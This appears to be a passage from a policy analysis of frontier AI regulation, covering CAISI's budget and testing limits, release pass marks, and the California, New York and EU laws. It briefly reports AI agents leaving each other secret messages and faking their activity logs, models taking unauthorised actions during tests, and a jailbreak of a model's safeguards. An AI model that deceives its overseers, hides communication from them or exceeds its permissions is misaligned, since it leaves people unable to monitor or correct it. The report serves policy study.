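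Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the statutes use different definitions. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The courts disagree more directly about why Hegseth acted, and a higher court may have to decide. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

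Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still did not sign, so a company with plenty of other customers can resist this kind of pressure. A company that depended on federal contracts would probably have given in. The September ruling makes it easier for officials to defend excluding a company that rejects a contract term. A term requiring tests before release would be easier to justify than the one Anthropic refused. But Lin's ruling, if it survives, should stop officials from using section 3252 to make contractors cut all ties with the company.

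### Is releasing a model protected speech?

On the day of the June order, the White House posted that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech, as Daily, Halse and colleagues report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A company fighting a release ban could cite that post against the government.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts may treat dangerous technical information differently. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government gave up the case after another publication printed similar material.

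The closest precedent for AI also involved export controls. In the 1990s the government required a licence to post some encryption software online, and a law professor, Peter Junger, sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may have more freedom to regulate what the code does.

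Model weights are harder to classify. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, which makes them look more like a machine than a pamphlet. But researchers publish and study them, and developers make choices about what a model will output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices made through algorithms are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Rozenshtein considers the status of weights unsettled.

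A ban on releasing models that can write working exploits would probably have a better chance in court than a ban based on a model's political opinions, because it concerns what the model can do. Open-weight developers seem to have the strongest speech claim, since they publish their work, but their releases are also the ones that nobody can reverse.

The review procedure would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before cinemas showed them. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal and carry the burden of proof. If judges treated models like films, a 21-day review followed by a prompt hearing would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than an order that lasts "until further notice".

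Companies are likely to bring two other constitutional claims, both under the Fifth Amendment. The amendment guarantees due process, so a company could demand notice and a chance to respond, though the September ruling suggests that courts may accept a hearing after the government acts if officials show real urgency. It also requires compensation when the government takes property, which can include trade secrets. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company has no claim if it submitted its secrets knowing how the government would use them. A testing law should therefore specify in advance who may see a model and for what purpose.

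Congress has to respect all of these limits too. A statute would remove the objection that officials have no power to act, but it could still violate the First Amendment.

### Which parts of a release code need Congress

| Part of the code | Could the administration impose it alone? |
|---|---|
| Publishing the August framework and setting deadlines for federal testers | Yes, by instructing agencies |
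| Testing before release for companies that sell to the government | Yes, through contracts |
| Reports on training and existing safety tests | Probably, while the Defense Production Act's information power remains in force |
| Licences before foreigners receive closed model weights | Yes, through export controls |
| Licences before foreigners use a model online | Doubtful, though officials did it in June |
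| Handing over every unreleased frontier model for testing | Probably not |
| Delaying a release to Americans | Not openly, though export controls had that effect in June |
| Fines for any developer that skips a test, or protection from lawsuits for one that passes | No |

Only Congress could clearly make a release code apply to every company and every customer. An administration that did not want to wait could publish a procedure, write it into federal contracts and require reports from the largest developers. Together, these measures would probably get most frontier companies to comply, since they want to sell to the government and can't easily do without foreign users. But a president could end the arrangement as quickly as Trump ended Biden's, and a company with no federal business could ignore much of it.

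## Whether government can test models well and fast enough

If Congress made every frontier company submit its models for testing, the obvious candidate to run the tests would be CAISI, which has very little money. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest came from a government technology loan spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, which probably explains why ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave the figure as $10 million in November.

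IFP estimates the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year, or roughly $454,000 with its allowances for overheads, contracts and computing. Dividing each proposed budget by the higher figure gives a rough idea of how many people it would support.

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus a share of the loan | 33 |
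| $20 million | Bill passed by the House Science Committee | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the administration has asked CAISI to do | 185 |
| $100 million | Amendment offered in the House Science Committee | 220 |

The committee approved its bill unanimously in June, although the chairman wanted more money and the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger version of the office would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set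 up. In early December, Congress had still not settled 2027 spending, and the stopgap law funding the government was due to expire on the 11th, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

CAISI has done a fair amount with its budget. NIST had counted 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first company agreements. But the count is a poor measure of quality, because a quick benchmark run and a month spent attacking an unreleased model each count as one. CAISI stopped publishing its findings in June. It has had no permanent director since the summer, and the head of NIST is filling in. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

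Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. It published detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of the model's announcement. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of government spending to testing as Britain does. That comparison exaggerates the need, since a model costs about the same to test in London as in Washington. More money also doesn't prevent every mistake, since models took unauthorised actions during the British institute's own tests.

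### What a test before release can establish

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, so the testers knew it could carry out the attack. They would have learned much less from ten failures, because a model that succeeds one time in twenty will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts with that model will almost certainly succeed at least once.

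Testers also have to work out how to get a model to perform at its best. Its performance depends on the scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a long task in steps. IFP says that evaluators must try different set-ups and then read hundreds of pages of the model's working. They may find that the model guessed an answer, or that it failed only because the question was faulty. An office without enough staff for this work can run the same tests as a well-staffed one and still report that a dangerous model is harmless.

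Jailbreaks are even harder to test for, because a tester has to find a weakness that nobody has described. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before it launched, but Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the safeguards within two days of the launch.

Users will keep finding jailbreaks that testers miss, because they have far more time to search. Suppose, for illustration, that a jailbreak takes an average of 20,000 hours to find and testers spend 2,000 hours looking. If people search at random, the testers have about a 10% chance of finding it. After launch, a million users trying for ten minutes each will spend about 167,000 hours and almost certainly find it. If the testers worked ten times as long, they would still miss it more than a third of the time. Even Sexton accepts that a decision to clear a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

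A newer benchmark shows both the value and the limits of testing. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale developed it with CAISI. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often disagreed with the experts about which questions were dangerous, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

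A developer can use that last finding to improve its safeguards before launch. The score of 67% is harder to use, because it doesn't measure whether a beginner with the model's help could make a chemical weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill. The partnership behind DualChem began in February 2025, so its first benchmark took 20 months. A test can go out of date faster than that, as the British institute's expert hacking exercises did.

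Some dangers have no accepted test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a developer could lose control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Congress can order an agency to test for these things, but the agency would first have to develop the tests.

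### Choosing a pass mark

A pass-or-fail rule needs a cutoff score at which officials hold a model back. Unless the test is perfect, any cutoff will sometimes hold back a harmless model (a false alarm) or let a dangerous one through (a miss).

Suppose companies release twenty models in a year, of which four are dangerous and sixteen are not. Officials give each one a hacking test scored out of 100. Each false alarm costs $100 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. The table shows the result of three possible pass marks, with the total cost if each miss does $150 million, $300 million or $1 billion of damage. (All the figures are invented.)

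| Hold back models that score | False alarms | Misses | Cost at $150 million a miss | Cost at $300 million a miss | Cost at $1 billion a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 6 | 0 | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| 55 or more | 2 | 1 | $350 million | $500 million | $1.2 billion |
| 70 or more | 0 | 2 | $300 million | $600 million | $2 billion |

Each pass mark is the best choice in one of the three cases. Better testing could reduce both kinds of error, but officials would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. That depends on how bad they think a miss would be, which is partly a political judgment. The threshold under the June executive order is classified, so outsiders can't tell which kind of error the NSA has chosen to risk.

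Dangerous models may also be rarer than in this example. If only one of the twenty is dangerous, and the test wrongly flags harmless models at the same rate, a pass mark of 40 would hold back about seven harmless models along with the dangerous one. Officials might have good reasons for being that strict, but they would look wrong seven times out of eight, and companies would press them to relax the rule.

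A second, longer test for models that fail the first would clear some of the false alarms, but it would need more staff. Officials could also set a lower threshold for flagging open-weight models, since released weights can't be recalled if the test misses a danger, although the August framework reportedly exempts these models.

### When the testers run late

Suppose the same twenty models come from five companies, and each takes one team of testers 30 days. That is 600 days of work. Two teams have 730 days between them in a year, so on average they can keep up.

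But companies often launch in response to each other. If five models arrive in the same week, the two teams finish the first two on day 30, the next two on day 60 and the last on day 90. A rule against launching before testing is complete would make one company wait three months, even though nobody had found anything wrong with its model. If companies may launch after 30 days regardless, three of the five models launch untested. The teams could divide their time and give each model 12 days, but they would miss more problems.

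OpenAI chose the second approach in the federal framework it proposed in June 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty. Even if it finished on time, it could only recommend changes. OpenAI reasonably argues that a company shouldn't lose months of sales because a government office is short of staff.

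Khan replies that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The requirement is weakest when the agency is busiest, and a law that looks mandatory becomes almost advisory. It may also encourage a developer that expects an unwelcome result to submit its model in the same week as everyone else.

Khan suggests paying for enough testers to match the work, or replacing automatic release with an extension of limited length. The extension would have to be long enough for testers to finish more tests. With five models, two teams would finish no additional tests in an extra 15 days, and two in an extra 30 days, leaving one model untested.

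The present voluntary system also lets a company release a model when the test period ends, even if the testers have not finished. Re-testing updated models would add to the workload, because a developer may update the same model several times a year.

### Who should do the testing

Private auditors licensed by the government, as several bills propose, could test models in place of a government agency. Companies could also choose their own evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do.

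| | Government agency | Licensed private auditors | Evaluators chosen by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Limited by its budget and hiring | Could grow with demand, but few exist yet | Quick to start, and some already work inside |
| Classified information | Easiest access | Slower and harder to arrange | Little or none |
| Company secrets | Whatever an agreement or law provides | Unredacted records, under the FRONTIER Act | Whatever the company allows |
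| Independence | From companies, but not from the White House | Further from the White House, closer to clients | Depends on the company's goodwill |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The companies | The company, or the evaluator's own funders |

A government agency's main advantage is access to classified information. A test of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons is better if the people who write it know what governments know about those weapons. Sexton expects private auditors to have more trouble getting this information. CAISI would also need better access, since Khan notes that many of the clearances and channels for sharing classified data don't yet exist in usable form.

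CAISI's independence is in more doubt than it was a year ago. ABC News quotes two former officials who said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That explanation has some support, because in June some of the officials who reacted to Amazon's warning had not been involved in testing Fable 5. Being closer to the president might also bring CAISI more money.

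Critics fear that officials could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders would probably not know. They can't easily check the testing procedure either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they reached in September after a lawsuit.

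Licensed auditors would be more independent of the White House, but they would depend on their clients for income. Khan also questions whether the United States needs them. The government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could probably assess them directly, and do so sooner than Congress could create a new profession. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessment may make sense as the number of models grows.

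Evaluators chosen by the company can start soonest and may see the most, but the company decides what they see. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators paid this way would have less reason to please the companies they examine.

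DualChem suggests a sensible division of labour. The government chose the subject, and Scale, a private company, built the test. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions. The questions are private, but Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so officials who use Scale's tests should make sure that Meta never sees the questions. The government also has to hire people who understand frontier models. Most of them have worked for the companies that build the models, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest.

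### Whether to fund CAISI first

OpenAI's framework would introduce compulsory evaluation only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. The best argument for waiting is that a weak compulsory test can do more harm than no test. If an office of 30 people has to clear every frontier model, it will either delay harmless models or approve models without examining them properly. A hospital that sees a government clearance may drop precautions it would otherwise take. One well-publicised mistake could also discredit government testing for years.

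The best case for a mandate now starts with how little funding CAISI, the voluntary testing office, has received. Groups with very different politics agree that it needs more. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says CAISI lacks a statutory basis and appropriate funding. Sexton wants $100 million a year for the office and says the institute has called for the same amount. Congress has given it about a tenth of that. No company's launch legally depends on CAISI, so a late test inconveniences almost nobody whom Congress listens to. If companies could not launch without a test, they would lobby for enough testers.

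A legal duty would also help with the problem that made Obernolte withdraw the amendment, because the cost of a defined workload is easier to estimate. IFP's whole $84 million, spread over twenty releases a year, comes to $4.2 million per release. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug, and such fees have helped the FDA hire reviewers and work faster since 1992. Frontier companies could pay a similar fee. It would have to be the same whatever the result, or the testing agency would have the same reason to be lenient as a private auditor.

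CAISI's weakness is a good reason not to give it a veto over every release straight away, but it doesn't justify leaving submission voluntary, because even a small office can choose the most worrying models to examine if it receives all of them. Congress could require companies to submit their models from the day a law passes, and let officials start holding models back only after the agency had finished, say, 90% of its tests on time for a year. Congress would also have to fund the agency in the same law, or it might never meet that target.

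## What binding rules have done in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI without waiting until governments could test every model. The laws leave most of the work to developers, who must write down how they manage the most serious risks and then follow what they wrote. None of the laws requires government approval before a model is released.

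| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the Commission can add others |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Any company that supplies such a model in the EU |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Sent to the regulator, under the code of practice |
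| Report on each model | Published by the release date | Same | Normally sent to the regulator by the release date, under the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
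| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

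The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a serious crime such as a cyberattack, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

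A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, reviews safeguards before a release, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not specify a threshold or a test. It requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment, so a company that seldom hires assessors could arguably comply by saying so.

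The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. Giving a model to selected partners for their own use counts as deployment, so in a staged launch like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, the report would be due before the public gets access. A delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now be a violation for any model above the computing threshold.

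A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would probably cover changes like those Stelling and colleagues criticised at xAI and Google DeepMind. But it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause training, since Anthropic published its reasons.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Staff who work on serious safety risks can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

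Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. To reduce opposition, lawmakers removed a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The version they passed in June barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text drops that ban and copies most of California's definitions and duties. It also lowers the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's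 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

The main remaining differences from California's law are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the office make rules, including further reporting requirements, and charges the large developers for the office's costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls some of these provisions a marked departure from that law.

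A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and renews it every two years. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials cannot use it as a ground for refusing an unsafe model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

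### The European duties and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable systems, which it terms "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A developer must tell the European Commission when it knows it is building such a model, so officials can learn of it before its release. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

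The act describes the duties in a few broad sentences, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 turns them into specific steps. Its safety chapter requires a developer to write a framework, set risk levels it will not exceed, and send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why the risk is acceptable. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

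A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the act by following these steps. A company that refuses has the same legal duties, but must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission also considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but an American company that ignores it has no equivalent duty under federal law.

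Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected in 2025 that other parts of the code and the act were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

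Kaplan's objection has some merit, because a code that companies are expected to follow can add duties that legislators never voted on. But Meta gave up less by refusing the code than it would have by ignoring a binding rule, because it can still try to comply with the act in another way. xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not every critic's main objection to the code.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that officials still prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which they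 had been holding with developers for a year, and will use the new powers where talks are not enough.

A fine based on revenue can be much larger than a fixed one. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier two-company example, releasing a model a month early was worth $200 million. If a 3% European fine were certain, it would exceed that gain for any company with annual revenue above about $6.7 billion.

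### Between a promise and a licence

These laws fill much of the gap between a voluntary promise and a power to approve releases. A developer in California still decides what its safety plan contains, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but the attorney general can now sue a developer that ignores its plan. Such a law doesn't require developers to apply for permission to release a model, so opponents of licensing can't fairly object that an official might delay an application.

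This design does less for people who want government to stop dangerous models. Suppose a company's framework lets it release a model that completes 150 of 200 expert hacking exercises if the company adds a filter. If the company adds the filter, publishes its report and launches, it has probably complied with SB 53, even if most experts think the filter is useless. If it had promised never to release such a model, the same launch could bring a $1 million penalty, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

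New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe their approach. The EU goes further by letting officials judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough and act if it has not. The European rules are therefore the strictest of the three on paper, but whether they are in practice depends on officials being willing to overrule a company about its own model.

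The three regimes also differ in who sees the information. California and New York make companies publish their plans, so journalists and competitors can check them, while most of what a developer writes under the EU code goes to the AI Office in confidence. A regulator can read material that would be dangerous to publish, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act on it.

### What has happened so far

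By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months and the Commission had held its full powers for four. The RAISE Act had not taken effect, so there is no evidence yet on how it works in practice.

Publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, according to SB 53. The law's main effect on these companies is that they can no longer withdraw a framework without replacing it, or break it without legal risk.

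SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required particular safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place before release, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not.

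The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had to publish both the plan and a report on the model. But only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the group could not take the case to court itself. There is no public record that he has sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, and without a ruling nobody knows how much leeway a company gets when its own plan is unclear.

California's decision that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable depends on how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour.

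The attack may have come closer to meeting this last definition than the officials' answer suggests. Mission Local reports that METR found OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A hacking test like OpenAI's is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer, so a prosecutor could at least argue that the exclusion didn't apply. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would probably not have helped.

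The public doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. New York's first totals are due in 2028.

**Investigations and fines.** There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 or of a fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted mostly under other laws. In January he ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual images, citing laws on child abuse material and business conduct, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). His November lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on older laws. Bonta is building an AI accountability programme with its own experts, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit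 and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). This may make cases under SB 53 easier to bring.

The AI Office in Brussels had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, Soares reports. The total is several times CAISI's likely staff, though the office has many other jobs. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had joined other groups in urging early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". If she is right, the quiet start is a little worrying for people who want strict enforcement. But four months is little time to investigate a company and let it respond, so the lack of fines does not yet show that the Commission is reluctant to enforce the rules.

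The Commission also has a political reason to be careful. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A small team of regulators facing a trade dispute with Washington may prefer another meeting with a developer to a formal case.

No public evidence shows that any of these laws has delayed or stopped the release of a frontier model. Federal officials, not these laws, delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 gave the company a legal reason to follow its framework, but OpenAI had written the framework before the law existed and has not said that it paused because of the law.

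Europeans have sometimes waited longer for AI products, and critics blame regulation. In 2024 Meta withheld a Llama model that could process images from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. That decision came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, and the main dispute at the time was over using personal data for training. The case suggests that legal uncertainty can keep a model out of Europe, but it is weak evidence about the effect of those duties.

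There is no good public estimate of what the three laws cost developers, but the revenue threshold limits the burden in California and New York. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of revenue for any company with the full duties. The EU has no such threshold for models with systemic risk, so the cost could matter more to a small European developer with one large model.

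### How California responded to its own law's gaps

*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best defence of starting with disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators may write a bad rule if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait too long. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can use to write better rules later.

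Events in the summer of 2026 support only part of this argument. The evidence that persuaded people to strengthen the law came from Hugging Face, the developers' voluntary statements and outside researchers, not from SB 53's reporting system. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and that the state needs better ways to evaluate models.

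Politicians and companies reacted quickly once they saw the gap. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Wiener told Mission Local that the state should have kept his original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

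In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set minimum safety standards, which each company now sets for itself. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, officials could order an immediate shutdown. They could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

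If these recommendations were adopted, California's rules would be much closer to the bills before Congress than to SB 53. But the legislature would have to pass most of them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. SB 53, a disclosure law, seems to have worked as a first step, partly because its failure was so visible.

### The fight over state laws

Critics of state AI laws argue that one government should regulate frontier models, because a model is the same product in California as in Texas. If 50 states each set their own deadlines and their own definitions of a frontier model and an incident, a developer needs lawyers to track them all, and the strictest large state ends up setting policy for people who can't vote there. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, argued in 2025 that pausing state laws would give Congress time to write a national framework.

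The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety was still small in late 2026. Illinois has also enacted a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both California's ordinary deadline and New York's. Costs rise much faster when laws conflict, for example if one state required a company to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret. New York can write further rules, which could create such conflicts later. The patchwork objection is also stronger for state AI laws on other subjects, such as discrimination in hiring, which apply to many more companies.

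Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state laws:

- In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, tied to federal broadband money, but Blackburn withdrew her support within a day. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban, according to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.
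- Later that year, Republican leaders failed to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill.
- In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to use federal funding as pressure. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. The department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reports.
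- In June 2026 a bipartisan draft in the House proposed a three-year override, which its authors later narrowed.

An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, gave the states' best reply during the 2025 debate. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, and she listed privacy and AI bills that states had passed and Congress had failed to pass. Hochul made a similar point, describing the RAISE Act as part of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta has warned against giving Congress sole authority because of its record of gridlock.

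Their factual claim still held in December 2026, when Congress had passed no law on frontier safety. It is a strong argument against removing state laws without replacing them, but a weaker one against a federal law with equal or stricter duties. California and New York have partly allowed for such a law by letting their officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. A developer could then follow one national reporting rule without either state repealing its law.
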